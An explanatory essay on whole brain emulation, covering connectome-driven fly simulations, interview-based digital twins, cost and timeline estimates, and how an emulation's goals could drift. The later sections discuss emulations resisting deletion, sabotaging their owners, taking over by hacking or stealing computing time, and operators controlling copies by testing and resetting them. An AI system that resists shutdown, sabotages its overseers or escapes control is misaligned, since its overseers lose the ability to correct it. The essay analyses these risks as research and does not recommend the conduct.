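About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington posted a deliberately absurd counterexample, *The digital sphinx*. They attached a model of the 302-neuron worm connectome to a simulated fly body. Random connections carried signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons. An artificial neural network connected the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs, and the team trained it by trial and error, rewarding it when the legs moved like those of a real fly.

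The fly walked realistically, with natural joint angles and coordination between its legs. Yet a worm has no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The researchers had not altered the worm's synapses, and all the learning took place in the network that translated the worm's activity into leg movements.

The sphinx shows why lifelike behaviour is poor evidence of a faithful copy. Training adjusts the translator until it and the brain model together reproduce a real fly's movements. A flexible enough translator can make up for a wrong brain model, so an observer who sees only the combined output can't tell whether the brain model is a fly's, a worm's or something else. Emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom defined it, requires the internal rule to be right as well as the output.

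The same problem could affect a human emulation. Suppose engineers found that a copied person spoke oddly, and trained an extra network to correct its output until friends recognised the original. The engineers would have good evidence that the copy talked like the original, but the training might have hidden a difference in what the copy wanted.

Three scientists reviewed the sphinx paper for the journal *eLife*, and they agreed with its warning but found gaps. The paper suggests that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's, but the researchers did not test one. Walking and a worm's wriggling are both rhythmic, so the translator may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. One reviewer suspected that a task such as visual navigation would be much harder to fake. The experiment also didn't exactly replicate Eon's method, because Eon's engineers chose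 the links between brain and body by hand and used trained controllers only for the movements. The sphinx shows that a convincing video isn't enough to tell whether Eon's connectome mattered, though it doesn't prove that the connectome was irrelevant.

Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who was not involved in the sphinx work, took it as a sign that other teams should also give a randomly connected network the same body and training, and see whether it behaves just as well.

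### Flies that play computer games

The next demonstrations had more complete data. In September 2026 HHMI's Janelia Research Campus, Google Research and their collaborators released a map of over 166,000 neurons in a male fly's nervous system. Virtual Fly Brain's *The first complete map of a male fly's entire central nervous system* (2026) describes the map as covering every neuron in the brain, both optic lobes and the nerve cord. Because the map includes the nerve cord, modellers can now follow a signal from the senses through the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles.

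Within days, programmers had connected the map to computer games. One, Alex Wormuth, used it to play the shooting game *Doom*. According to HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, he fed each frame of the game into the model's sensory neurons and translated the resulting activity into game controls. When the player took damage, the software stimulated two dopamine-releasing cells, which was meant as punishment. Gizmodo reported on another project in which the fly model controlled Mario, who jumped and repeatedly bumped into walls.

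The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the source code behind these projects. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he concludes that most of those he could check did not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. In one demonstration, the fly plays *Beat Saber*, a rhythm game. Its creator had acknowledged that the system was overtrained on a single song and failed on others. The system also made little use of what was on the screen. Other programmers had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as in the sphinx, or changed the strengths of the connectome's connections. Mineault finds these projects fun, but writes that in such cases "the connectome is beside the point".

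Even with a better map, he adds, modellers have to take values such as each synapse's strength and delay from other experiments, fit them, or assume they are the same everywhere.

### An untrained connectome in a body

An October 2026 preprint, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, comes closest to the comparison Cowley asked for. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues built a network of 172,433 neurons from a different map, of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They used Shiu and colleagues' published neuron model and numerical values unchanged, and connected the network to the NeuroMechFly body with two rules they wrote by hand. Neither the network nor the rules were trained, so no trained part could compensate for wrong wiring.

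They first tested 15 pathways with known roles in living flies, and wrote down the criteria for success beforehand. Seven passed fully. A pathway could usually activate its target if it supplied at least about 2% of the target's input. In one failure, the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's emergency take-off, couldn't activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron. The map doesn't record the electrical connection that the two neurons also have in a real fly. When the researchers added that connection by hand, the pathway worked.

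The researchers then tested the wiring in a simulated body. Twenty virtual flies, each with different starting conditions, searched nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour behind walls. With the measured wiring, they reached 95% of the sources. With a rewired network, in which every neuron kept its number of connections and its excitatory or inhibitory character but had different partners, they reached 18%. A fly that wandered at random reached about 7%. When the researchers replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position with its senses switched off, the fly reached 2%, so the successful flies were reacting to their surroundings.

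This is much better evidence than the video, because the right wiring succeeded where the wrong wiring mostly failed. But the network's role in navigation was narrow. One of the hand-written rules compares the odour on the fly's left and right to determine which way to turn. The network supplies a number that the researchers call valence, which sets how strongly the fly turns towards the odour, or away from it if the number is negative. They calculate it from the output of the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain involved in learning about smells.

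In a smaller arena with three sources, flies without a mushroom body reached none of them. When the researchers fixed the valence at 1.44, about what an intact fly produces, the damaged flies reached all three in every run. A single constant could therefore replace the mushroom body in this task, so the experiment doesn't show that the connectome computed the route. The rewired flies mostly recovered too, reaching an average of 2.55 sources. The measured wiring mattered because it produced a strongly positive valence without any tuning, whereas the rewired network's mushroom body was almost silent.

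Fixing the valence at zero in an intact fly had the opposite effect. The fly walked normally but never reached any food. Similarly, a small fault in whatever makes a goal attractive could change what a more complex emulation pursues without making it less capable.

The researchers also included a simple form of learning by letting one class of mushroom-body synapse weaken when they paired an odour with an unpleasant signal. Before training, all 20 flies reached the source of the odour. After six training episodes, none did, because the valence had fallen from 1.41 to −0.33 and the flies now turned away.

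In a control run, flies that received the unpleasant signal without the odour still learned to avoid the odour. About two-thirds of the neurons that should respond to particular smells were firing even when there was nothing to smell, so the punishment weakened their synapses. The researchers quietened these neurons by reducing the strength of one class of synapse elsewhere in the odour pathway to 15% of its original value. After this change, flies punished without the odour kept approaching it, and only those punished with the odour avoided it.

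A fault in how the model represented smells had thus made it learn the wrong lesson, even though both versions used the same learning rule. Before training, the flies had found food equally well in both versions, so testing their behaviour then would not have revealed the fault.

### Imitating people from interviews

Nobody has mapped a human brain neuron by neuron, so experiments that try to reproduce particular people work from their words instead. These experiments imitate people rather than emulate their brains, but they are the largest attempts so far to check simulated individuals against the real ones.

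In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans and had an AI interviewer talk to each of them for about two hours. They then gave a language model one person's transcript at a time and asked it to answer questions as that person would. The questions came from the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour), a personality test and some economic games. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

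On the General Social Survey, the simulated people gave the same answer as the real ones about 69% of the time. The real participants matched their own answers from two weeks earlier about 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the 85% that Park and colleagues reported. A score of 100% would mean that a simulation predicted a person's answers as well as the person's own earlier answers did. Simulations given only basic facts such as age, sex and politics scored about 71%, so the interviews improved the score, but much of it didn't depend on them. In the economic games, where people decide how to share money or whether to trust a stranger, the comparable correlation was lower, at 0.66.

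A larger follow-up in 2025 was less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared simulated people with their originals across 19 new studies. They built the simulations from each person's detailed answers to earlier questions. The simulations were about 75% accurate, but so were simulations based only on demographic information. The correlation between a simulated person's answers and the real person's was only about 0.2, though the detailed information did improve it.

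A simulation can have high accuracy but low correlation when most people give similar answers. Suppose 90 out of 100 people say they would return a lost wallet. A simulation that predicts "yes" for everyone is 90% accurate but can't identify the other ten. That may not matter much for predicting average opinion, but those ten are the important cases when the purpose is to copy a particular person's character.

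If an imitation of a person answers a survey as that person does, this is some evidence that it shares the person's goals. Someone who consistently ranks family above career probably cares about family, and an imitation that gives the opposite answer has got something wrong. But surveys mostly record what people say they value, and seldom how much they would give up for it. A factory system that gave harm too little weight could answer that harming people is bad and still harm fifty of them to make one extra unit. A survey would reveal this only if it asked about such a trade.

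The economic games come closer, since players choose between their own gain and someone else's, but the stakes are small and the games last only minutes. An imitation that shares money in a game just as its original does might still behave quite differently if it controlled a company's accounts for a year.

### The missing test

A person interviewed in 2024 may have different priorities by 2034, after having children or losing a job. The simulated version has the same transcript and, unless someone updates it, the same language model. Its answers may stay much the same for ten years, but since it has had no experiences in that time, this wouldn't show that its goals can survive experience.

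The animal models have a similar gap. Shiu and colleagues ran trials of one second each, with synapses that never changed. The virtual flies in the October 2026 study did learn, but only through one class of synapse, over a few episodes, and from a punishment that the researchers delivered from outside. In a living fly, dopamine neurons respond to what happens to the fly, and the mushroom body also influences them, so over a lifetime what the fly has already learned can affect what it learns next. The experiment didn't include this feedback, which might keep goals stable or slowly change them.

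In a proper test, researchers would first measure animals' preferences, such as how much bitterness a fly will accept to get sugar. They would then emulate some of the animals, give the emulations and their living relatives the same weeks of experience, and measure their preferences again at intervals. The emulations would pass if their preferences changed about as much as those of the living animals, and in similar ways. Mapping destroys the brain, so researchers would have to compare each emulation with the range seen in similar animals rather than with its own original. But they could run many copies of one emulation to see how far the copies diverge by chance alone.

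The emulations would also need working rules for learning throughout the brain, which a scan alone can't supply. Adriane Otopalik, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that change with experience is "what makes a brain a brain", and that designing a model that ignores it seemed odd to her. Even a successful test in flies would cover only a few weeks of learning, while an emulated person doing a human's job might have to keep the same basic concerns for decades.

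## Estimates of what a human emulation would cost and when it could arrive

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. In their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated what it would take to scan and run brains of different sizes. Schons (2026) added budgets and dates in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for Asimov Press. He led the survey project, so his forecasts are not an independent check on it. The first two rows of the table come from the survey and the last two from Schons.

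| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Images from one scan | 80 terabytes | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | 2–2.8 zettabytes (2–2.8 billion terabytes) |
| Cost of a first emulation | About $100 million | About $1 billion | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Forecast date | 2029–2034 | 2030s | Late 2040s |

### Why a scan destroys the brain

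To trace a brain's wiring, researchers need to see details about 10 nanometres across. Ordinary light microscopes can't distinguish details smaller than about 200 nanometres. Living tissue also scatters light, so these microscopes can't pick out individual cells more than about 1.5 millimetres below the surface, and a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Functional MRI reaches the whole brain, but each measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

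Electron microscopes show the finest details, but only in very thin slices of tissue. The main alternative, expansion microscopy, soaks dead tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies. The tissue swells to as much as twenty times its original width, so a 10-nanometre detail grows to 200 nanometres and becomes visible under an ordinary microscope. Researchers can also stain particular proteins in the swollen tissue, which helps them tell one kind of synapse from another. Both methods require the brain to be dead and cut into pieces.

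A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ cubes measuring 10 nanometres on each side. At two bytes per cube, images of the whole brain would fill 2.4 zettabytes, or about 15% of all the digital storage in the world in 2025. Compression could probably solve the storage problem, since one existing method shrinks such images by a factor of 128 and still allows neurons to be traced accurately. That would leave about 19 exabytes, enough to fill a few large data centres. Taking the images is harder than storing them. At current speeds, scanning one human brain in ten years would require about 30,000 electron microscopes.

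Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. In the largest sample of human brain mapped so far, about a cubic millimetre, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. In 2025, Google researchers reported that an AI system called PATHFINDER made this proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. Even if it did as well on a whole human brain, the job would still be a year's work for almost two million people.

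Estimates of these costs have changed quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks researchers could map the entire mouse brain for about $100 million, thanks to PATHFINDER, expansion microscopy and a technique that gives each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins. But researchers have demonstrated the colouring technique on only about one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain, so the new figure assumes it will work on a far larger scale. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on small animals, but it would have to fall to about one cent to map a human brain for a billion dollars.

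Scanning destroys the brain, so nobody can scan the same brain twice. The images show how large each synapse was at death, which gives some idea of its strength, but a medium-sized synapse might have been growing, shrinking or staying the same. Researchers can compare scans of several animals at different stages of training, but each animal has somewhat different wiring, so the comparison shows average changes and not what happened to any one synapse. Scanning several animals also multiplies the cost of mapping, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider prohibitive for mice even in small volumes of brain.

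A scan could therefore give an emulation its starting point, but the rules for how it changes afterwards would have to come from experiments on other brains, which for a human emulation would mostly be animal brains. Researchers can keep alive and study some pieces of human brain removed during surgery, but this tissue has no experiences to learn from.

### The shortage of data

Zanichelli and colleagues found that a lack of data limits brain models more fundamentally than a lack of hardware. A gaming computer can run a simple model of every neuron in a fly's brain, but researchers don't know what values to give the neurons and synapses. To find these values, they need to record the activity of neurons in living animals.

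The best recordings of the roundworm cover about half its neurons, for a few minutes at a time. In mice, researchers have recorded a million neurons at once, about 1.4% of the brain, but only twice a second. Recording all 86 billion neurons in a human brain 200 times a second would produce about nine million times as much data as the mouse recording. Human recordings are far smaller than those in mice because the optical methods require genetic modification. In one study, surgeons inserted a probe into patients during operations and recorded about 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain.

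Modellers would therefore have to infer how most human neurons behave from their shape, wiring and chemistry. This is difficult even in a worm. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

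The largest simulation of a human brain shows the gap between computing power and data. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The simulation ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, the chips also used to run AI systems. The team had no wiring diagram of a human brain, so they estimated the connections from MRI scans that divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide. They then adjusted the model until its activity resembled a person's brain scans, reaching a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. The model still wasn't a copy of anyone's brain. Matching a scan is much easier than matching the activity of individual neurons, because many different patterns of firing give the same average.

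### The cost of running an emulation

The hardware needed for a human emulation depends mostly on its synapses. Estimates of their number range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The calculation below uses 170 trillion, or about 2,000 per neuron. Suppose the computer stores 16 bytes for each synapse and updates it every tenth of a millisecond, using eight arithmetic operations each time. It would need

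$$1.7 \times 10^{14} \times 16 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes of memory}$$

$$1.7 \times 10^{14} \times 8 \times 10{,}000 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations per second}$$

The first figure is 2.7 petabytes, or 2,700 terabytes. Both are close to Schons's estimates of 1–3 petabytes and about $10^{19}$ operations per second.

An H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory and can perform about $6.7 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second of the kind needed here. Holding the synapses in memory would take about 34,000 of these chips, and doing the arithmetic would take about 200,000. But the program has to read 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times a second, and each chip can read only about three terabytes per second from its memory. Reading the data that fast would take about nine million chips. Schons calls this problem the "memory wall".

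A better program can avoid most of this work. Human neurons typically fire only a few times a second or less, so nearly all the updates are to synapses where nothing has happened. The program can skip a synapse until a signal arrives, then calculate in one step how the synapse has changed since the last signal. If this takes 100 operations and happens once a second, the arithmetic for synapses falls by a factor of 800, and the program has far less data to read. It still has to store every synapse, so memory capacity now determines the number of chips.

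That leaves about 34,000 chips. Schons gives 20,000 for a model with the simplest kind of neuron. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, an emulation would cost between $40,000 and $68,000 an hour. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, which would cost $80 million at $40,000 an hour.

The published estimates disagree about how much computation an emulation needs. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about $10^{14}$ operations per second, while Schons estimates 50 to 100 times as many. The lower figure probably leaves out most of the work of updating synapses. The two sources agree on memory, so if memory determines the number of chips, the disagreement hardly affects the hourly cost.

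A bigger uncertainty is how much detail an emulation needs. Sixteen bytes can hold a few numbers, such as a synapse's strength and how recently it was active. If the proteins in each synapse also mattered, and storing them took a hundred times as much information, the cost would rise to at least $4 million an hour. Learning would also require more memory, since the emulation would have to keep some record of each synapse's past activity.

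These chips could not run the emulation much faster than a living brain. Synapses are idle most of the time, but the voltage inside each neuron changes continuously, so the program has to keep updating it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a detailed model of a neuron needs up to four million operations per second. For 86 billion neurons, that is $3.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations for each second of brain time. If they wasted no time, 20,000 to 34,000 chips could perform four to seven times as many. In practice, they would be waiting for messages from one another much of the time. Such waiting is the main reason the Fudan simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time.

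Adding chips would speed up an emulation only up to a point. To run a thousand times faster than a brain, as in Salamon's example of an emulated research team, the computer would have to finish each step in a ten-millionth of a second, but a message between two machines takes roughly ten times that long. Such speeds would require purpose-built hardware or a much simpler model of the brain.

At today's prices, an emulated engineer would cost at least $40,000 an hour to run, or 200 times as much as a living engineer who charged $200 an hour. Nobody expects to have an emulation to run today, however, and if the price of computing halved every three years, the cost would fall to about $250 an hour by 2048. The high running cost is a good reason to doubt that the first emulations would quickly number in the billions, but a weaker reason to doubt that anyone would use them.

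### Forecast dates

Schons forecasts the first human emulation for the late 2040s, if researchers first emulate an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a larval zebrafish. He warns that the human date could be wrong by 20 to 50 years, so his forecast allows for one as late as the 2090s.

His budget also depends on prices continuing to fall. He expects the entire first emulation, including the recordings and the model, to cost tens of billions of dollars, but he calculates that at current prices the first map of a human brain alone would cost about $100 billion.

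Schons also expects the emulation to be a generic human brain, without one individual's memories and personality, because researchers won't have enough data from any one brain and will combine data from many. He treats copying a whole identity as a further, more speculative step and gives no date for it. The hope that an emulation would inherit a trustworthy person's goals depends on that step.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, described human emulation as "likely a few decades away" and gave the same three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish. These estimates add little independent support, because the institute was announcing the same survey and Anton Arkhipov, who co-wrote it, works there.

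People also often cite 2064 as the median forecast, the year by which a human emulation is as likely as not to exist. Some attribute the date to the 2008 roadmap and others to a later model by Sandberg. The later model seems the more plausible source, since a median requires a probability distribution over dates, which a statistical model would produce. The year is within Schons's margin of error, but it shouldn't count as further evidence for his forecast unless the assumptions behind it are known.

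### Will other strong AI come first?

Even by the advocates' dates, other kinds of AI have at least two decades to reach human ability before emulation does. Zanichelli and colleagues list chess, Go, software development and parts of mathematics among the tasks on which AI had approached or passed human performance by 2025. Schons began studying emulation mainly because he hoped it would make advanced AI safer, but he writes that he is now less certain of this, given the speed of AI development.

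Brain mapping is one measure of that speed. In 2018, reconstructing a fly neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work. By 2021, better automatic tracing had cut this to 19 minutes of proofreading, about 35 times less, and PATHFINDER has since reported a further 84-fold improvement on mouse tissue. Emulation has progressed much more slowly. Forty years after the first worm connectome, nobody has built an emulated worm that learns as a real one does.

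Brain emulation also receives much less effort than other AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. More money would help, but developers of other AI can test a change by running a program, while emulation researchers have to wait for animals to grow, tissue to absorb chemicals and microscopes to finish scanning. Strong AI of some other kind will therefore probably arrive first, though both dates are uncertain and the order could be different if progress in other AI stalled for decades.

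Emulation could also arrive first if governments stopped the development of more capable AI but allowed brain research to continue. Such a moratorium would have to last a long time, though. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting twenty years would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Governments might also enforce it by restricting large collections of AI chips. An emulation would need tens of thousands of these chips, so the moratorium would favour emulation only if governments made an exception for it.

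Alternatively, AI could do the neuroscience. PATHFINDER is far from strong AI, but it has already removed much of the work that made mapping a mouse brain look unaffordable. Similar tools might learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, or design better experiments. If specialised tools improved enough while general AI stalled, emulation could still arrive first.

Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process of emulation as much as it has sped up tracing. The process takes dozens of sequential steps, many of which depend on chemistry and physical work. Faster thinking wouldn't shorten the wait for experiments unless the AI also found a way to make them quicker or run more of them at once.

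If strong AI did the research needed for emulation, it would arrive first, but the gap might be a few years instead of several decades. People might still be deciding how much power to give AI systems when the first emulation was ready.

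## How the goals of an accurate emulation could change

Suppose researchers solve all these problems and emulate a kind, honest volunteer without error. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) start from the same assumption in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, a paper about whom to copy first. The emulation would begin with the volunteer's memories, personality and values, and its own experiences would shape it from then on. They think a mind that cannot die will very probably turn malicious towards people at some point.

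They give no estimate, but the reasoning works for any risk that stays constant. If a mind has a 0.1% chance of turning malicious in each year of its experience, it has a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand of those years. If the yearly risk falls as the mind's character settles, the total risk may stay small however long the mind runs.

### Life as an emulation

Scanning destroys the brain, so when the emulation woke up, the volunteer would be legally dead and their house might belong to their children. If the operator ran a thousand copies, all of them would remember being married to the same surviving spouse.

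Running fast would isolate the emulation from living people. At a thousand times normal speed, it would wait nearly three hours for a friend to finish a ten-second answer, and more than five years for the friend to come back from a weekend away. The chips described in the previous section could manage at most about seven times normal speed, which would make conversation tedious but possible. At either speed, the emulation would probably spend most of its time with other emulations, many of them its own copies. The copies would share its opinions and blind spots, so they might not object when it convinced itself of something a friend would have questioned.

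An emulation that managed a thousand others might also be able to pause, rewind or delete any of them. Few people have ever had that much control over anyone, so the volunteer's past behaviour is weak evidence of how a copy would use it. Feygin and colleagues recommend choosing someone who avoids conflict, cares about everyone's welfare and has little interest in power. They would also observe candidates during a long training period, as NASA did with its early astronauts. This screening might exclude people who already enjoy dominating others, but it can't reveal habits that would form only after years of being obeyed.

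In the factory example, the system switched to the harmful plan once the weight it gave to each injured person fell below 0.02. An emulated manager might start with a weight of 1 and get used to deleting subordinates, so that the weight halves with each year the manager experiences. The weight would fall below 0.02 during the sixth year. If the emulation ran at five times normal speed, this would take a little over one calendar year, and the owners might not have noticed any single change.

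The manager's subordinates have a different problem, which is that somebody owns them. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma, who belongs to a company called OpenMind. She is a composite of thousands of people's scans, with mental abilities at least equal to a normal adult's. OpenMind confines her without pay, deceives her into thinking she has escaped, and erases her memory if she then does something it dislikes. Her goals sometimes change for the worse when the engineers put her through social exclusion, betrayal or bereavement, so the engineers adjust her until this mostly stops.

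Bradley and Saad invented Emma to raise ethical questions, and they say her story is not a prediction. The story can't show how often mistreatment would change an emulation's goals. But they usefully compare her to a prisoner, who has good reasons to follow the prison's rules without sharing its aims. Emma's good behaviour under supervision is therefore weak evidence of what she wants.

An emulation of a decent person might also turn against its owner without any goal drift. Many people believe that slaves are entitled to resist. If the volunteer believed this before the scan, an emulation that sabotages its owner is acting on the volunteer's original values. To check whether the emulation's goals have changed, the owner could start the copy saved on the first day, tell it truthfully what has happened since, and ask what it would do. If the saved copy would also choose sabotage, experience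 has given the emulation new information but has not changed its goals.

If an emulation sabotages its owner because its values have drifted, restoring an earlier copy would undo the drift. But if it still has the volunteer's original values and turned to sabotage because of what it learned, a restored copy would do so too as soon as it learned the same facts. The owner would then have to keep it ignorant or treat it better.

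### Selection among copies

An operator who runs many copies of an emulation can select among them instead of waiting for experience to change them. Copies will differ slightly, and if some do more work than others, the operator will want more of those. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes how this could lead to superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, somewhat like the workers in an ant colony.

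An operator could save an emulation at its most productive, run copies of it on short tasks, and delete each copy when it finishes to free the chips for the next. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour. But an emulation that wants to stay alive has a reason to escape, so the operator will get more work out of one that sees the next copy as an adequate replacement.

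It isn't obvious that anyone would accept being deleted. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards believing that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Someone who takes the first view might see deleting an hour-old copy as no worse than forgetting an evening out. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

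A philosopher's answer to a survey is poor evidence of what they would do with ten minutes left to live. Shulman also notes that the question was about a person's own future self, whereas a deleted copy leaves behind a sibling that split off earlier. But an operator needs to find only one willing person, because the rest of the staff can be copies of that person. Each copy starts from the same saved state and so faces deletion for the first time, which means that if the first few hundred accept it without resisting, the rest probably will too.

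The next step is to improve the copies by trial and error, using the best of each generation as the template for the next and deleting the others. The operator could vary the copies' education or alter the brain model itself, as the next section discusses. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. Deletion is therefore important to the method, because an operator who had to keep every failure running would soon run out of computing power.

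Selecting copies for their output can also change their values, if the two are correlated. Suppose that across 1,000 copies, output has a weak correlation of 0.2 with willingness to cut corners. The most productive copy will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in output, so its expected willingness to cut corners is $0.2 \times 3.2 = 0.64$ standard deviations above average. If the operator uses the most productive copy as the template for the next batch, and does this five times with as much variety in each batch, the average willingness to cut corners rises by about 3.2 standard deviations. Even if the volunteer was unusually scrupulous, a typical copy would then cut corners more readily than almost any copy in the first batch.

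The correlation could also be negative. Conscientious people are often good workers, and if the same is true of emulations, the same process would make the copies more scrupulous. Nobody knows whether the correlation would be positive or negative for emulations, and it might differ between jobs.

Shulman also argues that if a skilled emulation can earn more than its hardware costs to rent, someone will make another copy. More copies lower wages and raise rents until each emulation earns just enough to keep running. A new lineage that is slightly more productive can then pay slightly more for hardware, which raises rents beyond what its competitors can afford. Superorganisms would have this advantage, so Shulman expects them to make up most of the population in an unregulated market.

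At that point, refusing an improvement becomes dangerous. Suppose an alteration raises output but might cause insanity or change what the emulation cares about. A lineage that turns it down may no longer be able to pay for its hardware, while one that accepts it survives if the alteration works. After many rounds, most survivors may descend from lineages that took such risks. In Shulman's account, the result could be a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered "utterly devoid of value".

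A government could ban these practices, but Shulman doubts that the ban would last if other governments allowed them. He cites economic models in which emulations double the size of an economy every few weeks or faster. A country that kept the ban would soon be far weaker than its rivals. He also describes a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would see that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism might see it as routine deletion on a larger scale, since it could replace its dead members once it had built more hardware.

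Shulman takes part of this worry from Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, which warned that unrestrained competition among emulations could eliminate happiness, humour and conscious experience. People have these alongside their useful abilities, but in describing the essay, Salamon explains that engineers might one day build the job skills separately. A worker that could do accounts but not enjoy music might then be cheaper to run than one that could do both. *ems evolve* (2017), a blog post, plays down the danger, placing this outcome in the distant future and only in a world where no single power is in control.

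This kind of stripping down has happened to viral RNA. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman put the RNA of a virus in test tubes with everything it needed to be copied. Shorter strands copied faster, and over many transfers the RNA lost most of its length, including genes needed to infect a cell. *Technology will destroy human nature*, an essay that compares humanity's future to this experiment, suggests that people could come under pressure to discard anything that new technology had made unnecessary. But Spiegelman's RNA could succeed only by being copied quickly, while customers might want an emulation to be trustworthy or good company as well as fast.

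Even a small advantage is enough for selection to transform a population. Suppose one copy in 1,000 is a variant that multiplies 5% faster per generation than its rivals. If $p$ is the variant's share of the population after $t$ generations, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{999} \times 1.05^{t}$$

The variant makes up half the population when the right-hand side equals 1, which happens at $t = \ln 999 / \ln 1.05 \approx 142$. Its share is about 1% after 50 generations, 12% after 100, and 95% after 200. Human generations last about 25 years, so the variant would take around 3,500 years to reach half of a human population. If an operator decided every week which copies to multiply, it could reach half of a population of emulations in less than three years.

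The equation doesn't include the variant's values. The variant might multiply faster because it never stops to ask whether a job will hurt anyone, and the operator might notice only that it finishes sooner. By the halfway point, half the workforce would no longer ask that question, even though no one had decided to make that change.

In nature, most variants with a 5% advantage die out by chance while they are still rare. An operator who measures each copy's output can remove much of that luck. But an operator or regulator could also look for the harm and impose a fine. A fine equal to 6% of the variant's growth each generation would turn its 5% advantage into a disadvantage of about 1%, and its share would shrink.

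Selection could also change how emulations feel about being owned. According to *Superintelligence 18*, another discussion from the reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, Bostrom suggests that such minds might be much like slaves and that their makers might select them for liking it. That would make revolt less likely, but a lineage that began with someone who valued independence would have lost that goal.

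### Control by whoever runs the copies

An operator can also change an emulation's goals on purpose, without touching the brain model. Suppose a company wants its emulated accountant to hide a loss, and the accountant refuses. The company can delete that copy, start again from the saved state and try a different argument. If each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds is more than 99%. Each copy hears its argument for the first time, whereas a living accountant would remember the earlier attempts and become suspicious.

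The company can then save the copy of the accountant that agreed and use it as the starting point for a worse request. Each step may be small enough for a fairly honest person to accept under the right pressure. Almost everyone probably has some combination of fear, flattery and false information that would make them do something they would normally refuse, but in ordinary life nobody gets thousands of attempts to find it.

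This makes an emulation's safety depend on the character of whoever holds the file, who may not be the person the volunteer agreed to work for. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company sells special editions of Emma to militaries and totalitarian governments. A thief could also copy the file and experiment on it in private. Shulman expects an unusually strong temptation to pirate emulations, because labour would make up a much larger share of business costs than software does now. The owner would still have the original and might never discover the theft. Thieves could then train their copy for fraud while other copies went on working honestly.

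In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) consider a different kind of theft, the theft of computing time. They argue that emulation would be comparatively safe if computer owners could keep control of their machines, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time were easy to steal. Salamon raises a similar possibility, that copies of a single person could take over by hacking.

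Computer security also affects selection among emulations. When computers are secure, a lineage has to earn or buy the means to make more copies. If lineages can instead break into other people's machines and copy themselves there, those with the fewest scruples about stealing may grow fastest.

Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on whether the computers running emulations can be kept secure. If so, they think that making the technology open would make it safer, presumably because no single group would then control it. If computers are hopelessly insecure, openness may be more dangerous. They suspect that security is achievable, so they tentatively favour open research and open-source software. Publishing the software would not require publishing anyone's scan, which is the file a thief would most want.

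They also suggest that developing emulation sooner, while computers are slower, would be safer because its effects would be more gradual. With less computing power, an operator could run fewer copies and test fewer variants in a year. They say with less confidence that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since the initial population of emulations would then be larger, which would presumably make it harder for one person's copies to dominate.

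### Resetting copies to a saved state

To limit goal drift, Shulman proposes that an operator thoroughly test a saved copy of an emulation by putting it in staged situations and inspecting the running software for signs of disloyalty. If the copy passes, the operator runs duplicates of it for short periods and replaces each one with a fresh duplicate before its values can change much. Members of a superorganism would consent to this because they would rather be deleted than drift away from the group's aims.

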